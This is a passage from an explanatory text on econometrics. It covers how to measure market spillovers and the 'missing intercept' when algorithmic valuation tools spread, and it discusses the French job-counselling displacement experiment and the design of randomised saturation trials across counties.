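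For auctions and matching markets, Munro (2025), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, estimates spillovers from a single market by rerunning its allocation rule on reweighted data. The method applies to rules under which people gain nothing by misreporting what they want. It does not suit house sales, because they follow no fixed rule and county records omit the losing offers.

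### The missing intercept

Some effects reach every market at once. Suppose pension funds see valuation models succeed and put more money into rental houses everywhere, raising prices by 2 percent in all counties. The year constants in Raymond's equation would absorb this 2 percent. Rings would not recover it either, since no county is far enough away to be unaffected. Macroeconomists call this lost common part the missing intercept.

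Researchers usually estimate the national effect with a model of the whole economy. They have to specify how households, firms and lenders respond to prices and interest rates, and the estimate depends on those assumptions. *The Missing Intercept* (Wolf, 2023) offers a shortcut for changes in private spending, such as the spending that followed the American tax rebates of 2008. Comparing households can show how much more rebate recipients spent, but not how that spending changed incomes, prices and interest rates for everyone.

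Wolf sets out conditions under which the economy adjusts to extra private spending exactly as it adjusts to extra government spending. Economists have estimated the effect of government spending from national data over time. If a dollar of government spending raises total output by about a dollar, the indirect effects on everyone else roughly cancel out, so the missing intercept for the rebates is close to zero and the comparison between households gives about the right national figure.

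This reassuring result does not carry over to house prices, because an investor who buys an existing house adds very little to output. A similar shortcut would need a well-measured national change in housing demand from another cause, and a reason to believe that prices respond to algorithmic investors in the same way. The second is doubtful because these investors choose different houses from other buyers.

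### Experiments that randomise the share treated

Some experiments avoid much of this difficulty by randomising how many people in each market receive the treatment. The best-known example is *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013), which studied a French programme that paid private agencies to help young, educated people find work. Each caseworker had 30 clients instead of the usual 120. Critics of such programmes say that when one person gets a job, somebody else misses out on it.

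The experiment covered 235 local employment areas, sorted into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned one area to each of five offer rates, so that 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible jobseekers would be offered the programme. They then randomly chose which jobseekers in each area would get the offer. To measure the second-order effect, they compared jobseekers who were left out in the other areas with jobseekers in the 0 percent areas, where no one was offered the programme.

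The table gives early estimates, in percentage points, from Crépon and colleagues' 2012 slides. The outcome is the chance that an unemployed participant had a durable fixed-term job after six months.

| Comparison | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered help, against others in the same area | +2.8 | +5.1 | +1.6* |
| Not offered help, against areas with no programme | −0.9* | −3.9 | +0.8* |
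| Offered help, against areas with no programme | +1.9 | +1.2* | +2.4 |

*Statistically indistinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level. The +2.4 for women is significant only at the 10 percent level.

An ordinary trial, which compares men only within each area, would have found that the programme raised men's chances by 5.1 points. But 3.9 points of that gap came from losses among the men who got no help. If half the eligible men in an area were offered the programme, the average man's chance would change by 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × (−3.9) = −1.35 points. Men as a group would be slightly worse off, though these estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

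The gains did not last either. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and publicises randomised trials of social policy, reports that people offered the counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work after eight months, but that this advantage was gone after twelve. The slides had estimated that the programme created about twice as many jobs for participants as it cost others. The later working paper concluded that the programme had "very little net benefits".

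Even this design depends on how the market is defined. Jobseekers with less education were not eligible, and some of them may have lost jobs to the people who got help. The slides raise this problem and note that in a very large market the losses might exist but be spread too thinly to measure, as with the 19 counties that lost money to Elm. The working paper finds more displacement where educated jobseekers compete mainly with one another, which is where the experiment's definition of the market fits best.

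Development economists, including Egger and co-authors in a study of cash transfers in Kenya, have randomised whole communities for the same reason. Munro and colleagues build their simulation using a trial in the Philippines that randomised cash transfers by village. The transfers changed the price of perishable foods such as eggs, which affected the health of children in ineligible families.

### What a trial of an algorithm would need

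A trial on the French model would offer pricing or valuation software to none of the firms in some markets and to a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the firms in others. Whoever ran the trial would need to be able to both provide the software and withhold it. An online marketplace could do this with its own pricing tool, using product categories as markets, although many sellers already use other software. No one running a trial could withhold the private models of house investors.

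A state government could instead randomise the shared input by drawing lots for the order in which counties put their records online. This would remove the doubt about why some counties went first, but not the spillovers between them. To measure the spillovers, the state could treat each group of neighbouring counties as a market and vary the share of its counties that go online early. Researchers could then compare prices in the counties still on paper across groups to see whether buyers and money had moved.

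Such a trial would need many counties. Raymond's 400 counties would make 40 groups of ten, or only eight groups for each of the five shares. The French experiment had 47 areas for each share, and its estimated overall loss of 0.9 points was still not statistically distinguishable from zero. Raymond's county averages were too noisy to detect even a 2 percent price effect, so a 1 percent spillover would be undetectable too.

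Raymond's price rise took about three years to appear, so officials would also have to keep some counties' records off the internet for at least that long. It is too late to run the trial in her four states, because every county's records are now online. A new trial would need a place that still keeps its records on paper, or an input that investors don't yet have, such as the results of building inspections.
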